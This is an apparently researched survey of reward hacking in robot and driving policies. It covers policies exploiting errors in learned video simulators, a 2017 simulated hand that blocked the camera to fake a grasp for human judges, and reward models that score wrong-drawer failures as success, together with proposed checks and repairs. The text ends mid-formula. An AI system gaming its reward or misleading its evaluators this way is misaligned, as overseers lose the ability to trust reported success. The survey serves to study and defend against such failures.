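Jiang and colleagues call such errors *hallucinations*, meaning systematic mismatches between generated and real outcomes when a policy acts in the model. In their example, the generated video shows a gripper closing on an object and lifting it, but the real robot fails at the same task. They say hallucinations occur because errors build up over a rollout and the policy's actions drift away from the model's training data, two problems described earlier.

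The training data can make false successes especially likely. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) note in *PlayWorld* that people record demonstrations to teach robots tasks, so most of the footage shows success. A model trained on this footage has few examples of missed grasps and tends to predict success for a grasp that should miss. In their tests on a robot arm, false success was the most common error of models trained on data collected by people. When they fine-tuned policies in such models, several runs partly collapsed into actions that earned high reward in the model but were poor or nonsensical in reality.

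Amigo and colleagues used a learned video model to train a policy for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a dexterous hand. The task was to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The video model has 1.4 billion parameters and was originally trained on 16.5 hours of unstructured robot activity. The reward came from a classifier that checks whether a frame looks like part of a demonstration of the task. In one rollout, the policy moved the empty hand into a lifting pose, and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it, pulled by what the paper calls an "invisible force".

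Amigo and colleagues computed the gradients in this system through a much smaller latent model rather than through the large video model, and kept training the small model on video that the large one generated. This avoided an enormous computation but did not protect against exploitation, presumably because the small model also learned the large one's mistakes.

In another of their tasks, a policy exploited the reward without relying on errors in the simulated physics. A four-legged robot had to push a cube into a small football goal. It received a reward of 10 for frames in which the cube reached the goal and 1 for other frames that looked like progress. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away, collecting rewards of 1. Doubling the length of the training episodes produced a policy that scored in four of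 ten real-world attempts.

### Collecting the failures

Amigo and colleagues used the exploits to find and repair faults in the G1's simulator. In each of seven rounds, they ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and recorded what happened. They then fine-tuned the video model on the original data plus everything collected so far, and trained a new reward classifier. Each round added between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of recordings, for a total of 4.4 hours. People also controlled the simulated robot using a headset and motion sensors, and collected more data wherever the model's predictions looked wrong.

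After fine-tuning, the box no longer jumped or slid in the rollouts that Amigo and colleagues show. They ran seven rounds, which suggests that new exploits kept turning up, but they don't describe what each round found or whether an old exploit came back in another form. The shrinking amount of data in the last two rounds shows only that they ran the robot for less time, not that the exploits were running out.

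The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts, which is impressive for a policy that learned from scratch in generated video, without demonstrations. An imitation policy trained on 231 demonstrations did about as well, succeeding in seven of ten. The final policy's success rate doesn't measure the effect of patching, because Amigo and colleagues give no success rate for the exploiting policies they ran on the robot. A policy trained with PPO in the same video model succeeded once, so repairing a simulator doesn't guarantee that a policy will transfer. However, the PPO policy may have failed because it was poorly optimised rather than because it exploited the simulator.

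In a related comparison, all three policies trained with the small latent model alone as the simulator failed every real attempt. On the G1 data, the spread of that model's predictions was only 0.275 times its error, compared with 0.665 for the large model. Amigo and colleagues call the small model "confidently wrong", and a penalty based on its spread would have been far too small.

Running a policy known to exploit its model can reveal the model's errors. This is acceptable when the worst outcome is that a robot hand misses its object, but it would be reckless with a driving model unless the trials took place on a closed track or in another simulator.

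Jiang and colleagues use a milder version of the same idea, which they call co-evolution. They train the video model on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy, improve the policy inside the model, record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, and refine the model on those. They also start many rollouts from *keyframes*, recorded moments near a decisive contact or a previous failure. The model then predicts only the critical part of the task, so its errors have less time to build up before the grasp.

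They tested this on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks that stands in for the real world. Each method could use 2,500 recorded attempts for each group of ten tasks. The table gives average success rates in per cent, where WMPO is an earlier method that treats its video model as an ordinary simulator:

| Starting policy learned from | No further training | Reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself | WMPO | WoVR |
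|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per task | 40.5 | 44.6 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
| All demonstrations | 88.1 | 89.7 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

On the longest tasks, WMPO left the policy that started from one demonstration at 13.8%, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. One would expect this result if errors accumulate over a rollout. But WoVR also uses a larger and more accurate video model than WMPO, so the table doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed.

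In a later reproduction, Chen and colleagues ran WoVR without co-evolution, training the video model once and then freezing it. On three of the four task groups, the policy gained 12 percentage points over its starting point, compared with 31 in the original results for the same three groups, although the starting policies were nearly equal. Other differences, such as the length of training, could explain part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that a simulator needs fresh data from the policy it is training.

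Yin and colleagues tried to include failures in the simulator's training data before a policy could exploit their absence. A vision-language model looks at the table and proposes a task, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model attempts it. The instructions are sometimes deliberately worded in unfamiliar ways, which makes the robot act in more varied ways, including clumsy ones. The arm can run unattended for up to eight hours, and they collected 30 hours of this "play". A simulator trained on six hours of robot play predicted missed grasps, slips and collisions better than one trained on six hours of demonstrations.

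Fine-tuning inside the full play-trained model improved real success rates by up to 65% across two tasks, with 20 real trials for each version of the policy. Fine-tuning inside the model trained on demonstrations helped less and became unstable. Yin and colleagues report that real success fell when the policy exploited failures that the model had missed. Play did better partly because there was more of it, with 30 hours of play against six hours of demonstrations. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that training on play did not eliminate hallucinations.

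### Discounting doubtful video

More robot data is expensive, so Chen and colleagues leave the video model as it is and try to trust it less where it is wrong. They train a second network to give each generated clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. To make training examples, they replay recorded actions in the video model and compare the generated frames with what the camera actually recorded. The target score combines errors in depth, motion and visual features with a measure of image quality. During policy training, the network estimates H without seeing a real outcome, and the reward R becomes

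(1 − αH) × R

where α sets the strength of the discount.

The network detected hallucinations well in a small test of 50 clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. It scored a hallucinated clip higher than a sound one about 94% of the time. Scoring clips by low image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Hallucinated clips therefore tended to look better than accurate ones, which suggests that sharp video is a poor guide to a simulator's accuracy.

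GRPO weakens the discount because it compares rewards within a group. If the only success among eight rollouts is a hallucination, multiplying its reward by 0.8 or 0.2 does not change its advantage, since dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor. The discount matters only when the group contains another success. Suppose a group has one sound success with H = 0.1, one false success with H = 0.8 and six failures that score 0. At α = 0.3, the setting Chen and colleagues mostly use, the advantages of the two successes are about 1.9 and 1.3, so the update still strongly encourages the false one. At α = 1, the advantages are about 2.4 and 0.2.

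This may be why the results are mixed. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, the discount at α = 0.3 raised success from 69.2% to 77.2%. On the goal tasks, it lowered success from 64.0% to 61.6%, while α = 1 raised it to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to more severe hallucination in the goal tasks. As with λ, finding the right setting requires testing the resulting policies.

Chen and colleagues also tested their method on a real G1, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. In 40 trials per method, the original policy succeeded 67.5% of the time, the policy trained with WoVR 72.5%, and the one trained with the discount 80.0%. The lead over WoVR is three successes in 40, which could easily be chance, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They also don't report whether the policy learned to produce hallucinations that the scoring network misses.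 That network was trained on recorded actions and stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could exploit its errors in the same way as the video model's.

### Asking people which prediction is realistic

*RENEW* proposes correcting the model with human judgements instead of robot data. A person sees two predicted transitions and chooses the more realistic one. If the model currently gives them probabilities p₀ and p₁, the method takes the chance that a person prefers the first to be

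p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

and adjusts the model until this agrees with the answers. Suppose that the model gives a probability of 0.3 to a box jumping into a hand and 0.1 to the box staying put. The formula predicts that people will choose the realistic outcome only 25% of the time. When they choose it, training shifts probability away from the jump.

The wording of the question is crucial because a person asked which rollout is better at the task might well choose the one where the box ends up in the hand, which would reinforce the exploit. The same person would reject that rollout if asked which is more realistic. Judging realism requires knowing how boxes behave, but not how to operate the robot.

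A single answer carries little information about a whole predicted scene. Learning simple puzzle worlds from scratch took about a million answers to match the results of training on 1,000 recorded transitions. *RENEW* therefore starts from a trained model and focuses mostly on states where an ensemble's predictions differ. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, targeted questions improved the model, while evenly spread ones made it worse.

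In principle this repair needs no new robot data, only valid starting states. The answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true dynamics, whereas people will make mistakes. The experiments used small simulated environments and measured prediction error, but did not test whether a planner that had exploited the model stopped doing so. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement also has the weakness described in the previous section. If every network in the ensemble predicts that the box will jump, few questions will be about the box.

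### Stopping early and staying close

A policy that exploits the learned model can still work on the real robot. Yin and colleagues found that policies from their partly collapsed runs often transferred well. Their explanation is that training teaches the policy some useful behavior and some responses to situations that exist only in the model. Those responses may do little harm if the real robot never meets those situations. Yin and colleagues also report that real success fell after fine-tuning in the demonstration-trained model. The two findings can both be true of different runs, but they don't say how often each happened.

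According to the paper, small errors in predicted depth or contact shift the model's boundary between success and failure. A policy that trains for long enough specialises in cases that succeed only in the model, so its score there keeps rising while its real success rate falls. The paper recommends testing on the real robot during training and stopping when performance drops, penalising departures from the pretrained policy, or both, but it doesn't test either measure.

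Early stopping leaves the model unchanged but requires real trials at every check. With 20 trials and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

Some of these systems already stay close to a pretrained policy by design. Yin and colleagues freeze the original policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, and train only a small network that chooses the starting noise. The robot can therefore choose only movements that the original policy might have produced. Chen and colleagues include a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. Amigo and colleagues use neither constraint, and their policy, trained from scratch, learned to exploit flying boxes in the simulator. This contrast fits the advice to stay close to a pretrained policy, but it is weak evidence because the robots, tasks and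 models all differ.

*WoVR+* (2026) argues that existing methods either don't address reliability explicitly or deal with one problem at a time. The studies also leave different gaps in the evidence:

| Repair | Real data it needs | Did exploitation return afterwards? | Evidence from a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| More randomness in the simulator | Test games to choose the temperature | Not reported | None; tested in Doom |
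| Running exploits on the robot and fine-tuning | 4.4 hours, on top of 16.5 | Seven rounds suggest that it did | Success rate for the final policy only, none for the exploiting ones |
| Keyframes and co-evolution | 2,500 attempts per group of tasks, simulated in LIBERO | Not reported | Gains reported for the whole method |
| Autonomous play | 30 hours | Hallucinations remained | Better success on two tasks |
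| Hallucination scores | Recordings to train the scoring network | Not reported | Three more successes in 40 than WoVR |
| Human preferences | Starting states only | Not tested | None |
| Early stopping | Real trials throughout training | Not tested | Advice from observed runs |

A more direct test would be to repair a model, train a new policy in it for much longer than usual, and compare the policy's predicted and real success as training continues. The test would also measure how often a policy trained in the unrepaired model succeeds on the same robot.

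### A driving policy that read its simulator

comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot, encountered another kind of shortcut. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes training steering policies in two simulators built from recorded drives. The older, *reprojective* simulator uses a recorded frame and the estimated distance to everything in it to redraw the scene as if the car had been slightly to one side. The policy then learns to steer back towards the path the human driver took.

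Redrawing leaves faults, such as smeared edges where the original camera couldn't see behind an object. According to a companion blog post, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, some of these faults vary with how far the simulator has moved the car. The policy learned to use them to predict the right steering, which the comma.ai team calls "cheating". A policy could learn to steer left when one side of the image is heavily smeared, without using the lane's position. It would lose that cue on a real road, where there is no smearing.

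This case differs from the robot cases because the policy had no reward to inflate. It learned by imitating correct answers that the simulator supplied, and it found a clue to those answers in the images. The team limited the faults by keeping the simulated car within about four metres of its recorded position.

Their newer simulator is a world model that generates the video itself. An extra output, the plan head, predicts the path the car should take, which serves as the correct answer during training. To make the simulated car recover from mistakes, they give the model real frames from a few moments later in the drive, and the generated video must end where those frames begin. In one of their examples, a simulated traffic light turns green to match the recorded future.

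The blog post lists cheating as a limitation of the reprojective simulator but doesn't mention it for the world model. This omission doesn't show that the world model prevents cheating. The generated frames and the correct answers both depend on the same recorded future, so the frames might contain traces of where the car is about to go, much as the latent variable on the highway revealed the driver's next turn. This is speculation, and testing it would require comparing the policy's steering on generated frames with its steering on real frames of the same scenes.

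The team shipped a policy trained this way in openpilot 0.10, and Goff and colleagues report that their policies learned basic driving behaviour and are useful for driver assistance. This is somewhat reassuring, because any remaining shortcuts haven't stopped the policies from being useful in real driving. But the paper focuses on steering and leaves an end-to-end product that also controls speed to future work, and openpilot assists a human driver who can correct it.

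## Visual reward models that score robot failures as progress

A robot that practises on a real table, or in a simulator with accurate physics, has no generated video to exploit, but something still has to score each attempt. In a simulator, a program can read how far a drawer has opened. With a real robot, developers often have only camera images, so they train a network to compute the reward from them. If that network gives a failed attempt a high score, training makes the same failure more likely.

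### How a network learns to grade a robot

The simplest such network is a *success classifier*. Someone labels images of finished and unfinished attempts, and the network learns to output the probability that a new image shows a finished one. The classifier that rewarded Amigo and colleagues' humanoid was similar, since it checked whether a frame looked like part of a demonstration. Each classifier covers one task, so a new task needs new examples.

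Another method trains the network on human comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, and training adjusts the network until the preferred clips tend to get higher scores. Nobody has to define success, which helps when a behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to describe.

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The reward network may have predicted the judges' answers accurately, but the judges were wrong because a single camera shows little about depth. More comparisons from the same angle would have repeated the mistake. OpenAI's researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

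Most recent work uses *vision-language models* (VLMs), which are networks trained on images and text together. The model receives frames from a video and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a grade. This is useful in robotics because one model can grade any task that someone can put into words. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes models that answer yes or no, estimate progress, or choose the better of two videos. Others measure how closely their internal representation of a video matches that of the task description or a demonstration.

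Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, trained two visual reward models on recordings of real robots. The models score each attempt from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a perfectly completed task. Most of the available recordings show successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create examples of failure. They paired some videos with new instructions, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short to show tasks only partly done. The training set contains 45,072 graded examples.

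On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger model, RoboReward-8B, was off by 0.67 grades on average, the smallest error of the 22 models tested. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, was off by 0.91. Lee and colleagues then used both as rewards for a real robot arm, alongside a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

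| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Learned visual rewards can therefore teach a robot a great deal. The rest of this section is about what else they teach it.

### A closed drawer graded 5 out of 5

Some of the grading errors are obvious to a person. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a robot tried to pull out a drawer, but its gripper missed the handle and fell to one side. The drawer stayed shut, yet Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 graded the attempt 5 out of 5. It graded another attempt 2, although the drawer did open. It also gave a 5 to an attempt in which a toy monkey was still hanging in the air above the towel.

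Lee and colleagues then asked the same model to describe each video. Its description of the failed attempt correctly identified the box, the handle and the cans in the background, but wrongly added that the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. The researchers suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence. If so, the most dangerous failures are those that begin like a success, and a robot trained from demonstrations will produce many of them.

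Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on rewards that contained such errors. In Assemble-Nut, a simulated task, a robot arm must pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. A VLM classified each attempt as a success or failure, and this classification was the only reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but true success stayed at zero in all five runs. The VLM often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut, so the policy could collect rewards without reaching the peg.

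Their repair changes the instruction and leaves the VLM alone. They take three demonstrations and cut each one off at every time step, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and a few of finished ones. A second VLM looks at the first one's mistakes and proposes a more precise instruction, which the program keeps if it improves

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

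The second term has a small weight because rewarding a failure is worse than missing a success. A missed success slows learning, but the policy can repeat a rewarded failure. On a task that involves moving a can, the new instruction cut the share of unfinished clips graded as successes from 26% to zero, but it also cut the share of real successes recognised from 100% to 69%. Policies trained with the new instructions did better on every simulated task. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they did about as well as policies trained with a hand-written success test.

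However, all the failures in this procedure are the early parts of successful demonstrations. A reward model can learn from them that lifting a nut is not the same as assembling it, but no clip in the set shows a robot completing the action on the wrong object.

### Grades that depend on the wording

Rewording an instruction can improve a reward model's grades, but an innocent rewording can also make them worse. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept the video fixed and changed only the wording of the instruction. In their opening example, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" got a grade of 1 and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" got a 5.

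They tested 2,390 recordings from Lee and colleagues' benchmark with 21,673 paraphrased instructions, after three other language models had screened out any that changed the meaning. They counted a contradiction when a model graded the same recording 1 or 2 under some paraphrases and 4 or 5 under others. Rewriting an instruction from an action to a goal, or the reverse, produced contradictions for 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 9% and 11% with the two RoboReward models. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably helped.

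The effect on training is less clear. A robot learning one task normally gets the same instruction every time, so its reward won't switch between 1 and 5 but will be consistently right or wrong, depending on how that instruction happens to be worded. Jeung and colleagues didn't train any policies, but they had the models choose the best of 20 recordings. Across the 11 models, those with more contradictions chose worse recordings, with a correlation of 0.88.

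Averaging the grades over several paraphrases reduces the problem but requires more queries. Jeung and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model with a penalty for grading paraphrases differently, and contradictions on the hardest rewrites fell from 20% to 6%. Most of that gain may come from training on robot videos rather than from the penalty, because Lee and colleagues' smaller RoboReward model, built from a model of the same family and size, gets 9% without it.

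### The wrong drawer

The Assemble-Nut failure would be easy to catch, since anyone who measured true success would see that it was zero. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) describes a failure that is much harder to notice because the robot does get better at its task.

A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails at the task but pulls the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm, Luo and colleagues count the attempt as a *wrong-object failure*. They measure these distances from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward model never receives.

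The reward comes from Robometer, a VLM-based reward model also released in 2026. It receives eight frames of the attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and outputs the probability that the task has succeeded by the last frame. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and never from a learned reward. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and repeated this five times with different random seeds. As a control, they did the same with a *ground-truth reward*, which is the distance the middle drawer has opened, capped at 54 mm.

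Initially the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and committed a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
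| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

All five Robometer runs increased both success and wrong-object failures. The difference in wrong-object failures between these runs and the control was 9.2 points (95% interval about 5 to 13). The reward must account for this difference, because the control used the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of attempts. Three further runs with each reward gave a similar result.

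The published recipe penalizes the robot for every step and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In one large set of drawer attempts, the probability passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also did so earlier in the failures, at step 236 on average versus 295 in successes. Opening the wrong drawer could therefore be the quickest way for the robot to end the penalties.

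Luo and colleagues next ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one and no further training. Each row covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as the starting policy. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups has a wide interval, about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies had more wrong-object failures than any of the ground-truth policies. The differences in success are too small to distinguish from chance with this many trials.

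### Why the reward model looked accurate

A developer would probably have tested Robometer before using it, and it would have passed. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

That figure combines two very different comparisons. Against wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. Against all the other failures, in which the arm mostly achieved little, it was 0.914. The overall figure is their average, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object, or 17%, so

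0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The overall AUROC gives the smaller group so little weight that it would still have been about 0.76 if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success.

When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell nearly to zero, so they do depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that had opened the upper one (0.60). RoboReward-8B also failed to penalize handling the wrong object, giving the wrong-object failures an average grade of about 4.8 out of 5, the same as successes, although its rubric assigns such failures a 1.

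These results complicate Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a meaningful proxy for its usefulness in training. In their simulations, more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Luo and colleagues' policies did become more successful, so the two findings are compatible. But average accuracy depends on which failures the test set contains, and a policy changes the mix of failures as it trains. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot does the same thing to a different object. Lee and colleagues' relabelling could supply these with little effort, by pairing a video of one drawer with an instruction that names the drawer next to it.

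### Which outcomes become more common

Robometer gave wrong-object failures slightly lower scores than successes, so one might expect training to favour success and leave the other drawer alone. A standard result about *KL regularisation*, the kind of penalty that Chen and colleagues used to keep a policy near its reference, explains why both grew. Suppose training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

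Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and the KL divergence compares their distributions over whole rollouts. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one. Now define another policy, π*, by multiplying the starting probability of each rollout τ by the exponential of its reward and rescaling:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

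r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. Optimising under this penalty therefore multiplies each outcome's frequency by exp(reward/β) and renormalises.

Here is an example with invented numbers, although the starting shares are close to those in the drawer experiment. Let β be 0.3, and let every rollout with the same outcome earn the same reward:

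| Outcome | Starting share | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.60 | 7.39 | 1.26 | 38% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.55 | 6.25 | 0.88 | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.15 | 1.65 | 1.14 | 35% |

Wrong-drawer failures nearly double, even though the reward ranks them below successes. As β falls and the optimisation gets stronger, an outcome becomes more common for as long as its reward exceeds the policy's current average reward. That average starts at 0.28, and both successes and wrong-drawer failures score far above it. Training therefore makes both more common, while the large group of failures with little or no reward shrinks.

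Luo and colleagues saw this happen in a second set of drawer experiments, which began from a different policy and cabinet position. They compared each test attempt before and after Robometer training. Over five runs, 189 attempts that had first failed in other ways became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes did. Another 302 attempts went from those other kinds of failure to success.

In the invented example, stronger optimisation eventually helps. The wrong drawer's share peaks at 33% when β is about 0.13, the point where the average reward reaches the wrong drawer's 0.55. By β = 0.02, its share has fallen to 6%. If the wrong drawer earned 0.65 instead, it would eventually displace success. The share of successes would rise at first, then drop to 9% at β = 0.02, about half its starting value.

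Real rewards also vary between rollouts with the same outcome, so under strong optimisation the result depends on which rollouts score highest. In the second set of drawer experiments, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were failures involving the wrong object.

Luo and colleagues reached this stage in a more restricted experiment. Like Yin and colleagues, they froze the policy and trained only a selector for its random noise, but their selector chose from 24 fixed inputs. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice this familiar form of reward hacking, but the same formula also covers the case that is harder to detect, which comes first.

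For these selectors, the formula's predictions agreed well with the measured changes in 26 settings, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures. The formula is only approximate when training adjusts the whole policy, because it reweights old behaviour and training can produce new behaviour. Luo and colleagues matched β to the reward gained in training, then used the formula to predict how that gain would divide between outcomes. For Robometer, it predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and the measured increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs. For a reward based on a specially trained success classifier, it predicted twice the measured gain in success. The formula seems more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

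### Predictions made before training

The stacking experiments are the better test, because it is easy to fit an explanation to results that are already known. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a second cube serves as a decoy. The starting policy largely chooses a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes mostly makes it stack the decoy when it would otherwise have stacked the target.

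This changes the comparison. If the policy is in effect choosing between two positions, the decoy's score has to beat the target's score, and the average over all attempts is irrelevant. Luo and colleagues scored the starting policy's attempts with Robometer, wrote down a prediction for each of three arrangements, and only then trained:

| Arrangement | Average score, target stacked | Average score, decoy stacked | Predicted increase in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks before and after |
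|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. The first two arrangements contain the same two cubes in swapped positions, and Robometer gave higher scores to whatever came from the second position. A developer who happened to test the second arrangement would have seen wrong-object stacks disappear and might have concluded that the reward was sound.

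In the second row, the decoy's 0.52 is well above the 0.34 average over all attempts, so the rule that worked for the drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase here. Predicting the change correctly requires knowing which behaviours the policy can exchange for which. Luo and colleagues worked this out from what the starting policy did when they swapped the cubes, and they committed to the comparison in advance, so they didn't pick it to fit the result. Another team with an unfamiliar robot could easily pick the wrong comparison.

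### A check that needs no training

A developer can use this rule to test a candidate reward before training. The developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all of them with the reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they can replace, training is likely to make those failures more common. The test took between 120 and 512 attempts in Luo and colleagues' experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a real robot, a person could label that many videos by hand.

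The check was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, seven of them before training. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and eight use some version of Robometer, so they are far from independent. On videos of the real arm, the starting policy's wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average and its successes only 0.34, while the average over all trials was 0.10. The check therefore also flags the reward on real images, although the trials included only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes.

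This check can find only the kinds of failure that the developer names in advance and that the starting policy occasionally produces. A trick that emerges only during training, as the blocked camera view in the 2017 case may have done, would not appear in the first few hundred attempts.

If the check gives a warning, the reward needs to be replaced, since training less only delays the problem. In the second set of drawer experiments, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds. Success also rose steadily over those rounds, so stopping early would not have kept the benefit without the harm.

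One alternative is to train a success classifier for the specific task. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled drawer attempts, and using its output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying that output by Robometer's score brought no measurable improvement. But training a classifier for each task requires the labelling that general-purpose reward models were meant to avoid.

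### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' own repair needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program takes the eight moments that Robometer would score and renders them again with every object the instruction doesn't name returned to its original position. The robot and the named object stay where they were at each moment. If the arm has pulled out the upper drawer, the new pictures show that drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still closed. Robometer then scores these pictures with the original instruction.

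The average score of the starting policy's wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of its successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Wrong-object failures now scored below the overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted that training would not increase them. In training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, nearly the same as with the ground-truth reward. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

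Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back didn't help, so the benefit comes from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which cancels the reward whenever an unnamed object moves by more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts, it had nudged another drawer.

The repair erases any change to unnamed objects, so it also hides damage to them. A robot that opened the correct drawer but knocked a glass off the cabinet would still get a full score. The drawer policies showed no sign of exploiting this, since they opened the upper drawer about as often as policies trained on ground truth. The reset also does not correct mistakes about the named object, as with the monkey hanging above its towel.

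The method also needs a simulator that can restore and redraw any moment of an attempt. The resulting policy can run on a real robot, as it did here, but a robot that learns directly in a kitchen can't have its mistakes undone before the camera records them. A simulator that tracks every drawer could often supply the ground-truth reward directly, so the method is most useful for tasks where the objects are easy to simulate but success is hard to define in code. Luo and colleagues tested it on two tasks where a program could measure success to the millimetre, which made the evaluation possible, but they didn't test it on tasks where success is hard to define.

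## Trajectory scores used as rewards in driving

Driving developers can often score a planned path with an ordinary program instead of a network that judges video. A recorded drive comes with a map and the positions of the other vehicles, so the program can lay the planned path over the recording and compute whether the car would have hit anything. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, works this way. The planner receives sensor data and returns a *trajectory*, the car's path and timing over the next four seconds. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does.

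Planners use such scores in two ways. The first is a *trajectory scorer*, in which a network predicts how each path in a fixed list would score in the scene ahead. The car takes the path with the best weighted total of predicted scores. A program can compute the true scores during training, but on the road the positions of other cars four seconds ahead are unknown, so the network has to estimate the scores from camera images. The second is to use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this with a vision-language-action model and raised its NAVSIM score from 88.5 to 90.2 out of 100.

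Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, combine the two in a system called ZTRS. Its list holds 16,384 paths, which come from clustering recorded drives, but it never learns which path the human driver took in a given scene. Because the program can score every path in every training scene in advance, the policy doesn't have to try paths at random. Each update follows the gradient

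Σₐ Ψ(s, a) × ∇π(a | s)

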